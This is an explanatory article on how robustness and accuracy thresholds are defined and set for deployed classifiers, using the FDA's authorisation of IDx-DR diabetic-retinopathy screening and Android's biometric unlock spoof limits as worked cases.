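# How much robustness is enough, and how much accuracy to give up for it, in deployed models

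## What accuracy, robustness and a neighbourhood are

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs change. The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or a card payment, to one of several classes. A classifier learns from labelled examples and is then scored on a separate set of them, the test set. A model with a high score can still fail in odd ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a well-known image classifier mislabel photographs by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel's value, a change nobody can see. Models also fail when no one is attacking them. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, recount a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye photographs during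 training. In the clinics, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

Whoever deploys a model therefore has to decide which changes it must withstand, how often it must withstand them, and how much performance on ordinary inputs to give up in return. Making those decisions requires a few exact terms.

### Clean accuracy, the neighbourhood and its size

Write f for the model, X for an input drawn at random from those the model will meet, and Y for that input's correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered inputs that the model gets right:

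clean accuracy = P[ f(X) = Y ]

A test set supplies an estimate. Nine right answers out of ten make 90%.

The neighbourhood of an input is the set of altered versions on which the model has to stay right. It can be any set that somebody is able to describe. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the example of a photograph of a car together with every copy rotated by up to five degrees. Most research describes the neighbourhood with a distance d between inputs and a limit ε (epsilon), the neighbourhood size:

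N(x, ε) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The model has to cope with everything inside the limit, and the requirement is silent about everything outside it.

Most work on images uses one of two distances to measure how much a picture has changed. The maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one pixel. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In a picture of four grey pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Brightening just one pixel of the original by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.2 on both measures. A limit of 0.1 on ℓ∞ therefore allows the faint overall brightening but not the single bright spot, while a limit of 0.2 on ℓ2 allows both. This is because an ℓ∞ limit applies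 to each pixel separately, however many change, while an ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across the picture.

The same ε means different things under the two distances, and the gap widens with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. Shifting each by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the choice of distance and the size of ε as part of the robustness specification, so a robustness figure that omits either is incomplete. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that such distances reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, but add that none is a perfect measure. Rotating a detailed photograph by five degrees changes many pixel values, so the result can be far from the original under both distances, though any viewer would recognise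 it.

### Local robustness and robust accuracy

Local robustness is a property of the model at one given input x. The model has it if the prediction is the same throughout the neighbourhood:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x, ε)

This formula does not include the correct label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that local robustness makes a prediction stable but not necessarily correct, so a model that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong all around it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a model that returns the same class for every input, which makes it locally robust everywhere but leaves it with low accuracy.

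Robust accuracy repairs this by requiring both things at once. It is the share of inputs that the model gets right and goes on getting right across the neighbourhood:

robust accuracy = P[ f(X) = Y, and f(x′) = f(X) for every x′ in N(X, ε) ]

At ε = 0 the neighbourhood contains only the input, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can fall or stay the same but never rise. The definition also assumes that no allowed change alters the true answer, so ε must be small enough to rule out changes such as turning a handwritten 3 into an 8.

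Suppose a model gets nine of ten test inputs right. For three of those nine, some allowed change makes it go wrong, and for the other six it stays right under every allowed change. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. The tenth input counts against both figures. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some researchers leave out the inputs the model already had wrong, which would give the same model a robust accuracy of six out of nine, or 67%.

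Bosman and colleagues also object that a single percentage doesn't show how much change each input can tolerate. They instead use an input's critical ε, the largest change under which the model provably stays right. The nine correct inputs in the example might have critical values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. At ε = 0.03, six of them are still classified correctly, which gives the 60% above. At ε = 0.06, only three are, and robust accuracy is 30%. A second model whose six highest critical values were all just above 0.03 would also score 60% at ε = 0.03, but 0% at ε = 0.06.

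Global robustness covers all inputs instead of one. It is harder to define than local robustness, which cannot hold everywhere because any model that changes its answer has inputs right beside the point where the answer changes. Wang and colleagues found several substitute definitions in use and no agreement among them. Global robustness is also harder to check. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers commonly estimate it from local robustness at a sample of inputs, with no guarantee about the rest.

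### Deliberate and natural changes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered to make a model fail. Natural changes are unintended, such as rain on a lens, a new scanner in the hospital or a sensor wearing out. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites sensor noise and uncleaned data as reasons to care about local robustness even where nobody is attacking. Which kind of change matters depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote observe that resisting attacks can be crucial for a self-driving car and irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

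The right measure depends on whether changes to the input come from an attacker or from natural causes such as weather. An attacker looks for the worst version in the neighbourhood, so robust accuracy, as defined above, counts an input as a failure if the model errs on any version of it. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. If the model errs on only one allowed change in a million, an attacker who can find that change will defeat it, but under random noise it will almost always be right. For natural changes, testers therefore often report ordinary accuracy on a set of corrupted inputs, or the probability that a random change leaves the model's answer the same. Wang and colleagues describe both methods. A model can score very well on either measure even if any competent attacker could defeat it, so neither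 should replace robust accuracy where attackers are likely.

### Proof, and surviving the attacks tried

Robust accuracy covers every version of an input in its neighbourhood. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may move by up to eight brightness steps either way, the image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 versions, which is too many to test. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two alternatives. A tester can attack the model, usually with a program that follows the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input move its scores fastest), and count the inputs for which the attack finds no version that changes the answer. Or the tester can try to prove mathematically that no such version exists.

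A weak attack misses some failures, so the share of inputs that survive it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A proof method may fail to prove that a robust input is robust, so the share it proves is a lower bound. In the ten-input example, where true robust accuracy is 60%, an attack that defeats only two of the three fragile inputs would give 70%, and a method that proves five of the six robust inputs would give 50%.

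Brau and colleagues explain one way to prove a statement about so many versions without checking each one. The network is built so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate L as the input changes. The model picks the class with the highest score, so its answer can change only if the second-highest score catches up. Under the ℓ2 distance, the answer cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between these two scores divided by L√2. With a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, no change of size 0.35 or less can alter the answer. The true safe distance may be larger, so this radius is a lower bound. Exact methods also exist, but the computation they need grows steeply with the size of the network, and Bosman and colleagues judge that they do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

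Claims of proven robustness and results from attacks also differ in what it takes to overturn them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample refutes a claim of proof at a given input. A report that 60% of inputs survived an attack already includes failures on the other 40%, so one more failure doesn't refute it. A better attack can undermine it by lowering the overall figure.

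The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. The defence it examines adds random noise to an image, reads it at several resolutions and combines the readings by a special rule. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the defence had a clean accuracy of 89% and a robust accuracy of 62% against a standard package of automated attacks at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the noise and the combining rule were merely hiding the gradients from the attacks' search. They replaced the rule with a plain average, averaged the gradients over many random draws, attacked that easier model, and then fed the altered images to the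 original, unchanged defence. Its robust accuracy fell to 11%.

Attackers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran an attack in stages, and in the first version of their report a bug made the program measure each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Some altered images ended up ten times further from the original than the defence allowed. That put them outside the neighbourhood, where a failure does not count. The developer of the defence found the error, and the team corrected its figures. An empirical robustness figure therefore depends on the model, how hard the testers searched, and whether they stayed within the neighbourhood.

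A proof avoids the first worry, but it covers only the distance and size specified in it. Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual proofs are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image. They add that an input already altered by an attacker can also receive a certificate, because the proof covers the neighbourhood of whatever input the model receives. A deployer who hears "guaranteed robust" and drops other precautions may end up less safe.

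### Three decisions

The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling a model robust is too vague to be useful until someone specifies the range of changes and the degree of stability required. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach much the same view in *Lost in Vagueness*, where they examine EU regulation and ask what has to remain stable and against what. Anyone who sets a robustness requirement also has to decide how much accuracy to give up, in addition to choosing a neighbourhood and the level of robustness required within it.

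Choosing the neighbourhood means choosing a kind of change to the input and a limit, ε, on its size. Ideally both would come from facts about the deployment, such as what an attacker can alter or how much the lighting varies. Bosman and colleagues object that the usual method requires an expert to specify an acceptable ε in advance, which the expert may have no way of knowing.

The level is the share of inputs on which the model must be robust. If a deployer or regulator requires a model to reach a certain level before deployment, that level is an acceptance threshold. Freiesleben and Grote expect a tool that supports clinical decisions to need a stricter threshold than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A level means little unless the neighbourhood is also specified. The model in the example above meets a 60% threshold at ε = 0.03 but falls far below it at ε = 0.06,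 so a developer who is free to choose ε can meet almost any threshold by making ε small enough.

Organisations have to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness because the common ways of raising robust accuracy tend to lower clean accuracy. One of these is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. NIST says that in most cases no trade-off is mathematically best and that organisations have to choose according to the system and its use. A model with 88% clean and 55% robust accuracy is easy to discard if another has 90% and 60%, because it is worse on both measures. The choice is harder between the model with 90% and 60% and one with 84% and 70%, since each is better on one measure. If all errors are equally harmful and every attacker finds the worst allowed change, the second model makes fewer errors only when attackers supply more than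 37.5% of the inputs. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the second model does less harm overall once attacks exceed about 6% of inputs.

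## How an accuracy threshold was set for an eye-screening device

Medical regulators were deciding how accurate a test must be long before anyone asked how robust a neural network must be, so medicine is a good place to look for an acceptance threshold with reasons behind it. A well-documented case is IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image. The FDA based its decision largely on a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

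### The trial and its reference standard

Between January and July 2017, ten US primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye had four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. The software returned one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or image quality insufficient. That cutoff matters because American ophthalmologists recommend a yearly check for patients below it and an evaluation for treatment for those above it. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

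To score the software, the trial needed a reference standard, a set of answers it would treat as correct. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures at the same visit, through dilated pupils, with a different camera and a stereo technique that covers more than twice as much of the retina. They also scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. A person counted as having the disease if either eye reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or showed macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

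### Sensitivity and specificity

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to a screening test, because most of the people screened are healthy. Of the 819 participants with both a software result and a reference grade, 198 had the disease. A program that cleared everybody would have been right about 76% of them and found no one. Medical trials therefore split accuracy in two:

sensitivity = P[ test positive, given disease ]

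specificity = P[ test negative, given no disease ]

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for this change in recruitment.

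Both figures are estimates from a limited number of people. The 95% confidence interval was 81.8% to 91.2% for sensitivity and 88.3% to 92.7% for specificity. If the trial were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of the repeats. The interval for specificity is narrower because the trial had three times as many healthy people as sick ones.

A nearly identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop in the trial to richer reference images, novice photographers and a less selected group of patients. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat pictures that the software received, so swelling invisible in those pictures could not be counted as a miss. The trial's accuracy figures already include the effect of some natural changes to the input, such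 as pictures taken by beginners.

### The target and the tested minimum

The trial's published endpoints were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The interval for specificity lies entirely above its endpoint. The estimate for sensitivity is also above its endpoint, but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. If the trial was meant to prove that sensitivity exceeds 85%, it failed.

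The trial only had to show that sensitivity was at least 75% and specificity at least 77.5%. The paper's statistical methods give values below these as the null hypotheses, the claims that the trial had to refute. Success required rejecting both with at most a 2.5% risk of error on each, so the lower end of each 95% interval had to exceed its threshold. Both did so comfortably. The higher figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed.

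Setting 85% sensitivity as a target is much less strict than setting it as the tested minimum. The planners called for at least 149 people with the disease, which gives a device whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% about an 85% chance of beating a tested minimum of 75%. If the tested minimum were 85%, the same device would have a 2.5% chance, however large the trial. IDx-DR found 173 of the trial's 198 cases, more than the roughly 161 needed to beat a minimum of 75% but fewer than the roughly 179 needed to beat a minimum of 85%.

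A check on missing data confirms that the software had to beat 75% sensitivity, not 85%. Forty participants had no complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if every one of those grades had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. They still counted this as a pass because the whole interval was above 75%, even though it was also below 85%.

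FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics republishes, gives only the higher pair of figures and calls them performance thresholds. Anyone who reads only the summary would think 85% was the minimum. The stated reason for the figures is also weak. According to the paper, they reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", and FDA's summary repeats the phrase almost word for word. The size of a trial affects which figures it can test, but has no bearing on what patients need. The regulation that FDA issued with the decision contains no minimum for sensitivity or specificity. The two documents offer better reasons elsewhere, in what they report about doctors, current practice and the harm that errors do.

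### Grounds for an accuracy threshold

One way to justify the threshold is by human performance. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined eyes in the ordinary way and were scored against the same severity scale. Their sensitivity was 33%, 34% and 73%. The 75% minimum tested in the trial is just above the best of these, though the paper does not make the connection. A different comparison would have given a very different minimum. One based on the two weaker results could have been half as high. One based on the Wisconsin readers would be unattainable, because the trial used their grades as the correct answers.

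A second justification for the threshold is that the device would replace current practice, which may be no examination at all. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. If half attend, the disease is equally common in those who don't, and the examining doctor finds 73% of cases, then the existing system finds about 37% of all cases. A device with a sensitivity of 75% would find about twice as many if every patient were screened at an ordinary doctor's visit. This argument supports a lower threshold than comparison with a good specialist would. It is weaker where attendance is high or patients ignore the referral.

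Once a good test is on the market, a new one can be compared with it directly. In a non-inferiority trial the planners fix a margin, the largest loss of performance they will accept, and the new test passes if the data rule out a bigger loss:

lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) > −margin

If the margin is five points, a new test passes when the interval for its difference from the old test runs from −4 to +2. A test with an interval from −7 to +5 does not pass, even though it might be just as good. The margin needs a justification, and is usually set at the amount of extra harm that another advantage of the new test, such as a lower price, would outweigh.

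FDA's route for later devices is similar but has no margin. A manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. When IDx-DR's owner replaced the part of the software that judges image quality, it ran the new version on the pictures from the original trial. The 2022 file at Innolitics reports that sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%, while the share of people who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. It gives no limit on how large a loss would have been acceptable. FDA (2026) cleared another company's program, iPredict-DR, in July on a sensitivity of 85.6%, with an interval from 80.3% to 89.7%, and a specificity of 91.8%. Its summary also gives no minimum for either. A known weakness of comparing each device with its predecessor is that, if each may be slightly worse than the last, the acceptable losses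 can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

The remaining justification for the threshold is the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. In its summary for IDx-DR, FDA treats a missed case as the main risk because it delays treatment, but gives reasons why the delay is tolerable: the disease progresses slowly, later screenings offer further chances to find it, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist anyway. A false alarm leads to an examination that the patient was already supposed to have once a year. Most of the missed cases were also less serious. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above on the severity scale, although it missed three of the 19 people whose thickness scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

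Consequences of this kind got a later device accepted even though it had failed a threshold. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS, whose 2022 file is also at Innolitics, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower confidence limits had to exceed them. With one picture per eye it passed, with lower limits of 83.3% and 88.2%. With two pictures per eye it failed on specificity, with a lower limit of 85.2%. The company argued that the only consequence was some unnecessary referrals, which it said did "not involve any risks", and the instructions allow both versions. It also wrote that the program would not miss people who have the disease, though the two-picture version missed three out of 57.

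IDx-DR, iPredict-DR and AEYE's program are all authorised for the same use, but the lower limits for sensitivity of IDx-DR (81.8%) and iPredict-DR (80.3%) would have fallen just short of AEYE's minimum of 82%. The minimum was evidently chosen separately for each trial.

### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

The relative cost of errors can do more than excuse a missed goal. It can fix the operating point, the setting at which the program turns a score into a referral. Suppose that the program gives each patient a probability p of having the disease. Let M be the harm of missing a case and F the harm of a needless referral, each compared with the right decision for that patient. Referring the patient has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and not referring has an expected harm of p × M. Referral is the better choice when

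p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, after rearranging,

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left-hand side is the odds of disease, so the cut-off odds equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If one miss is as bad as nine needless referrals, the cut-off odds are 1 to 9, and the clinic should refer anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. Referring ten patients who are each at exactly 10% would, on average, cause nine needless referrals and find one case, so the harm caused would equal the harm avoided.

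Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built decision-curve analysis on this rule in 2006. They used it to compare whole tests by their net benefit, the cases found minus the false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by F / M:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × (F / M)

Among the 819 participants, IDx-DR found 173 cases and raised 65 false alarms. At the nine-to-one rate, that is equivalent to finding 173 − 65/9, or about 166, cases with no false alarms. Referring everybody would be equivalent to finding 198 − 621/9 = 129, and referring nobody to finding zero, so the device is clearly useful if the harms are weighed this way.

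Referring every patient without using the device would find the 25 people it missed, but would add 556 needless referrals, or about 22 for each extra case. For someone who thinks a missed case is worse than 22 needless referrals, referring everyone is better than using the device, provided that there are enough specialists and the patients go. The trial had recruited extra people at high risk. If only 12% of patients had the disease, as in AEYE's trial, the break-even point would be about 52 needless referrals per case at the published sensitivity and specificity.

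These exchange rates also apply to AEYE's failed goal. Taking two pictures per eye instead of one found one more case, 54 instead of 53, but caused 11 more needless referrals. That trade is slightly unfavourable if finding one more case is worth nine needless referrals, and favourable if it is worth 15. The one-patient difference could easily be chance, but the comparison still shows that the choice depends on how many needless referrals are acceptable for each extra case found. Neither company's file contains such an exchange rate, and Abràmoff and colleagues report only that IDx-DR's cut-off was set in advance. The example in the previous section used the same kind of weighing to find the attack rates at which the more robust of two models became the better choice.

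The rule works only if the probabilities are right, so it depends on the program's robustness. If darker pictures from a new camera lead the program to give a 10% chance of disease to patients who actually have it 20% of the time, the clinic will be using the wrong cut-off without knowing it.

### Repeatability across operators and cameras

FDA asked whether IDx-DR's result depends on who takes the picture. In a separate study, three operators using two cameras of the same model performed the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people, 12 with the disease and 12 without. The result was the same every time for 23 of them, and the other person got nine negative results and one positive. FDA reports this as 99.6% agreement in its summary.

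This is close to a test of local robustness, but the changes to the pictures arise naturally instead of being made by an attacker. A patient's neighbourhood is the set of pictures that different trained people might take of the same eyes with that model of camera. The 99.6% figure is less certain than it sounds. One of the 24 patients was unstable, which is compatible with a true share of unstable patients anywhere from almost none to about a fifth, and the analysis left out five sets of pictures that the software had rejected as too poor.

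FDA's summary does not state a minimum level of agreement for the device. The regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate how results vary with the user and the camera, and to test under the expected conditions of use, but it sets no limit on the variation. In a related test, untrained operators had to get four usable pictures from at least 80% of patients, and they did so for 96%. The summary does not explain why the threshold was 80%.

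IDx-DR handles poor images mainly by rejecting them. The operator tries again, up to three times, then dilates the patient's pupils and has three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and about 24% needed dilating eye drops. The label restricts the software to one camera model and includes an instruction to send patients with no result to a specialist. These measures narrow the range of inputs the software has to handle, but they take up patients' and staff's time. Abràmoff and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that the software's separate detectors for each kind of damage make it more robust to small changes in the image, though the trial set no requirement for this kind of robustness.

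Later manufacturers ran similar repeatability studies. Eyenuk tested its program EyeArt on 62 people, according to the 2020 file at Innolitics, and AEYE tested a version of AEYE-DS for a handheld camera on 21 people, according to the 2024 file there. Of the five studies compared here, only the one for iPredict-DR had a stated pass mark.

| Device | People | Agreement, same operator | Agreement, three operators | Required agreement |
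|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | 24 | 99.6% over all repeats, operators and cameras | (included in the same figure) | None stated |
| EyeArt, 2020 | 62 | 93.9% and 93.5% at two sites | 90.3% | None stated |
| AEYE-DS, 2022, one picture per eye | 22 | 98.5% | 97.7% | None stated |
| AEYE-DS, 2024, handheld camera | 21 | 99% | 95% | None stated |
| iPredict-DR, 2026 | 50 | 94.7% | 91% | 80% |

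The rows are only roughly comparable, because EyeArt and iPredict-DR were scored eye by eye and the others patient by patient.

FDA's summary for iPredict-DR gives no reason for the 80% threshold, and some arithmetic suggests that it is lenient. If a program had iPredict-DR's sensitivity and specificity but its errors on two pictures of the same patient were independent, its two results would agree 75% of the time for a person with the disease (0.856² + 0.144²) and 85% of the time for a healthy person. In the study's mix of 24 people with the disease and 26 without, that averages 80%. Such a program, as unstable as its accuracy allows, would therefore be on the borderline of passing the same-operator test. The test with three operators is harder, since the program would give three matching answers only about 70% of the time. iPredict-DR did much better on both tests than the threshold required.

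FDA may yet say more about such thresholds. An FDA agenda includes general guidance on AI-enabled devices in its B-list of documents to finalise. The guidance covers the devices' whole life cycle and what manufacturers should submit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The 2018 regulation still governs retinal software. It requires a confidence interval for every performance figure and leaves the minimum to be set for each device. The EU AI Act similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying one.

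## Accuracy and robustness thresholds for fingerprint and face unlock

Unlike the FDA, Google publishes one set of numerical limits for all manufacturers of Android phones that unlock by fingerprint or face. Some of these limits cap how often a deliberate attack may succeed. Google has also published a reason for the most important limit.

When an owner sets up the lock, the phone stores a description of the finger or face. At each later attempt a model scores how closely the new reading matches, and the phone opens if the score reaches a cut-off. Three rates describe how this can go wrong:

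false reject rate = P[ phone stays locked, given that the owner tries ]

false accept rate = P[ phone opens, given that a random other person tries ]

spoof accept rate = P[ phone opens, given a fake of the owner's finger or face ]

Accuracy is reported as two rates, false reject and false accept, for much the same reason that medical trials report sensitivity and specificity. Both are measured on people who present their own fingers and faces in the ordinary way. Mohan (2018) points out in *Better Biometrics in Android P* that these rates describe a model well on random inputs but do not account for deliberate attacks. The false accept rate indicates how likely a thief is to unlock a stolen phone with his own thumb, but not with a gelatine cast of the owner's print lifted from the screen. The spoof accept rate measures the risk from such spoofs as an attack success rate, the share of deliberate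 attempts that succeed under a stated test.

### Android's three classes

*Measure biometric unlock security*, a guide for testers from the Android Open Source Project, sorts sensors into three classes, with Class 3 the strongest. It separates fakes that are easy to make (Level A) from those that are harder to make (Level B). The table combines the guide's limits with the permissions and timeouts in the project's compatibility rules for Android 17, which manufacturers have to follow.

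| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof accepts, all fakes | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Spoof accepts, Level A | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Spoof accepts, Level B | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Spoof accepts, any single type of fake | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False accepts | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| False rejects | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| PIN or password needed | every 72 hours | every 24 hours | every 24 hours |
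| Extra check after 4 idle hours or 3 failed attempts | no | yes | yes |
| Other apps can use the sensor | yes, including for cryptographic keys | yes, but not for keys | no |

The limits allow a fake to unlock a Class 3 phone 3,500 times as often as a random stranger. The testing guide also lists a limit on false rejects, but the Android 17 rules only "strongly recommend" it. Manufacturers must meet the security limits, but they can exceed the false-reject limit as far as customers will tolerate.

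The overall 7% limit applies to all the fakes together, so a phone can meet it even if one type works well. Suppose testers try ten types equally often. If one type opens the phone 40% of the time and the other nine each do so 3.3% of the time, the average is just under 7% and the phone can still qualify for Class 3. An attacker who knows this will use the type that works. The rules strongly recommend, but don't require, keeping each type below 7%.

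The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), compares two imaginary systems on ten types of fake. The first catches every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, or 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each type. The first is less secure, because anyone who learns of the tenth type gets in every time. It would be better only if something kept attackers from using that type. If every undetected fake opened the phone, the first system would exceed Android's 40% cap on the tenth type and qualify for none of the three classes, while the second, at 15% for each type, would qualify for Class 2.

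### A neighbourhood made of fakes

Nobody has a useful way to measure the distance between a finger and its gelatine copy, so testers of phone locks cannot use a perturbation size ε to define which attacks to test. Instead, they list the fakes an attacker could produce and grade them by how hard they are to make.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies sign-in technology, gives the clearest grading of spoofing attacks in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Level A covers what an untrained person can do in a day with ordinary equipment, such as printing a face from social media or a fingerprint left on the phone. Level B allows up to a week, some skill and better source material, which is enough to make a silicone cast of a print, a paper mask or a video of the owner blinking. Level C attacks take experts more than a week and include silicone face masks and model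 fingers that imitate sweat and veins. Laboratories test six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B but none from Level C, so certification does not cover Level C attacks.

Limits on the attacker's effort thus serve the same purpose as ε, but they correspond to real constraints, such as whether a thief has a week and some silicone. However, these limits change over time. The FIDO Alliance expects to regrade attacks as the know-how spreads, so a phone's certificate can go out of date even if the phone hasn't changed. In 2023 the Alliance added deepfake videos, which count as Level A if a cheap tool can animate the face from a single photograph.

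The list of fakes to test is also never complete. According to ISO/IEC, one could easily define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from current materials, since age, moisture, thickness and mixture all affect the result. Error rates measured on one set of fakes may not hold for another, or even for the same fakes used by a more skilful tester.

For each type of fake, testers search by hand for the worst case. Under the Android Open Source Project's protocol for faces, they hold the fake 20 to 80 centimetres from the phone and move it in ten-degree steps up, down and to each side. They may also bend a printed photo at the cheeks, change the lighting or smudge the lens. They keep the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, then make at least ten attempts against each of at least ten enrolled people. A type of fake counts only if it would match the owner with spoof detection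 switched off. Otherwise, a manufacturer could get an excellent score by testing with badly made fakes.

### Google's reason for 7%

Mohan justified the figure by saying that most fingerprint sensors had a spoof accept rate of about 7%, which made it "an appropriate standard to start with" for other kinds of sensor. This is an argument from current practice, like the comparison of an eye-screening device with ophthalmologists. It has some force because people were already using fingerprint unlock, and a face sensor that resists fakes equally well is no worse by that measure. Manufacturers could also clearly meet the limit.

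But the argument would have supported a limit of 15%, or almost any other number, if most fingerprint sensors had scored that. Mohan gives no figures on how often thieves use fakes or what they gain by it, so the argument shows that 7% was normal but not that it was safe. Equal rates for fingerprint and face unlock may also carry different risks, because a thief may find the owner's fingerprint on the stolen phone but needs a photograph, and probably a name, to fake the face. And if most sensors score about 7%, many will be so close to a 7% limit that chance will decide whether they pass.

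Mohan thought that the limit could fall as sensors improved. In the Android 17 rules, eight years later, it is still 7%.

Some critics think 1% would be right. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, drawing on a Computerworld report, quotes Frances Zelazny, the head of Anonybit, who calls Google's figure "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec, who calls the standard "laughably bad". Both work for biometrics companies, which might gain if people trusted phones' own sensors less. But Meier has a point about the stakes. Many people now use the phone's sensor to release passkeys, which replace passwords for online accounts, so a fake finger can open those accounts as well as the phone.

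The critics' 1% and Google's 7% measure different things. The 1% is the share of fakes that the spoof detector alone mistakes for real. The 7% is the share that open the phone, which means getting past the detector and also matching the owner. If a detector misses 10% of fakes and 70% of those match, 7% open the phone. iBeta, a testing laboratory, treats these as separate tests with separate measures. A detector that missed 1% of fakes would still be far stricter than Android requires, since at most 1% could then open the phone. But the case for 1%, as the article presents it, is that the biometrics industry expects better performance, which is another argument from current practice, based on a comparison with better products.

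An enforced limit may also produce better sensors than it requires. The FIDO Alliance notes that manufacturers will aim well below the limit because results vary between tests and failing is costly.

### Fewer permissions for weaker locks

When a sensor's spoof accept rate exceeds 7%, Google restricts what it can unlock and how long the owner can go without entering a PIN, rather than banning it. Under the two-tier system of 2018, Mohan explained, a weak sensor could unlock the phone but could not approve payments or authenticate the owner for other apps. It also stopped working after four idle hours until the owner entered a PIN or used a stronger sensor. The current three-class system is looser in one respect, because a Class 2 sensor, with a spoof accept rate of up to 20%, can authenticate the owner for other apps.

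Tiering makes sense if the expected harm from an attack is its chance of success multiplied by the harm a break-in does to the owner. Suppose a 7% success rate is tolerable for a sensor that protects bank payments. For the same number of attacks, a sensor with a 20% rate leads to no more expected harm if each break-in is at most 35% as harmful (7/20). For a sensor with a 30% rate, the limit is 23%. Neither the guide nor the rules contain such a calculation, and there is reason to doubt that a break-in is that much less harmful on lower-tier sensors, because even a Class 1 sensor unlocks the phone, and whoever unlocks a phone can usually read the owner's email.

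The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If a fake succeeds with probability s each time, independently, then

P[ success within k attempts ] = 1 − (1 − s)^k

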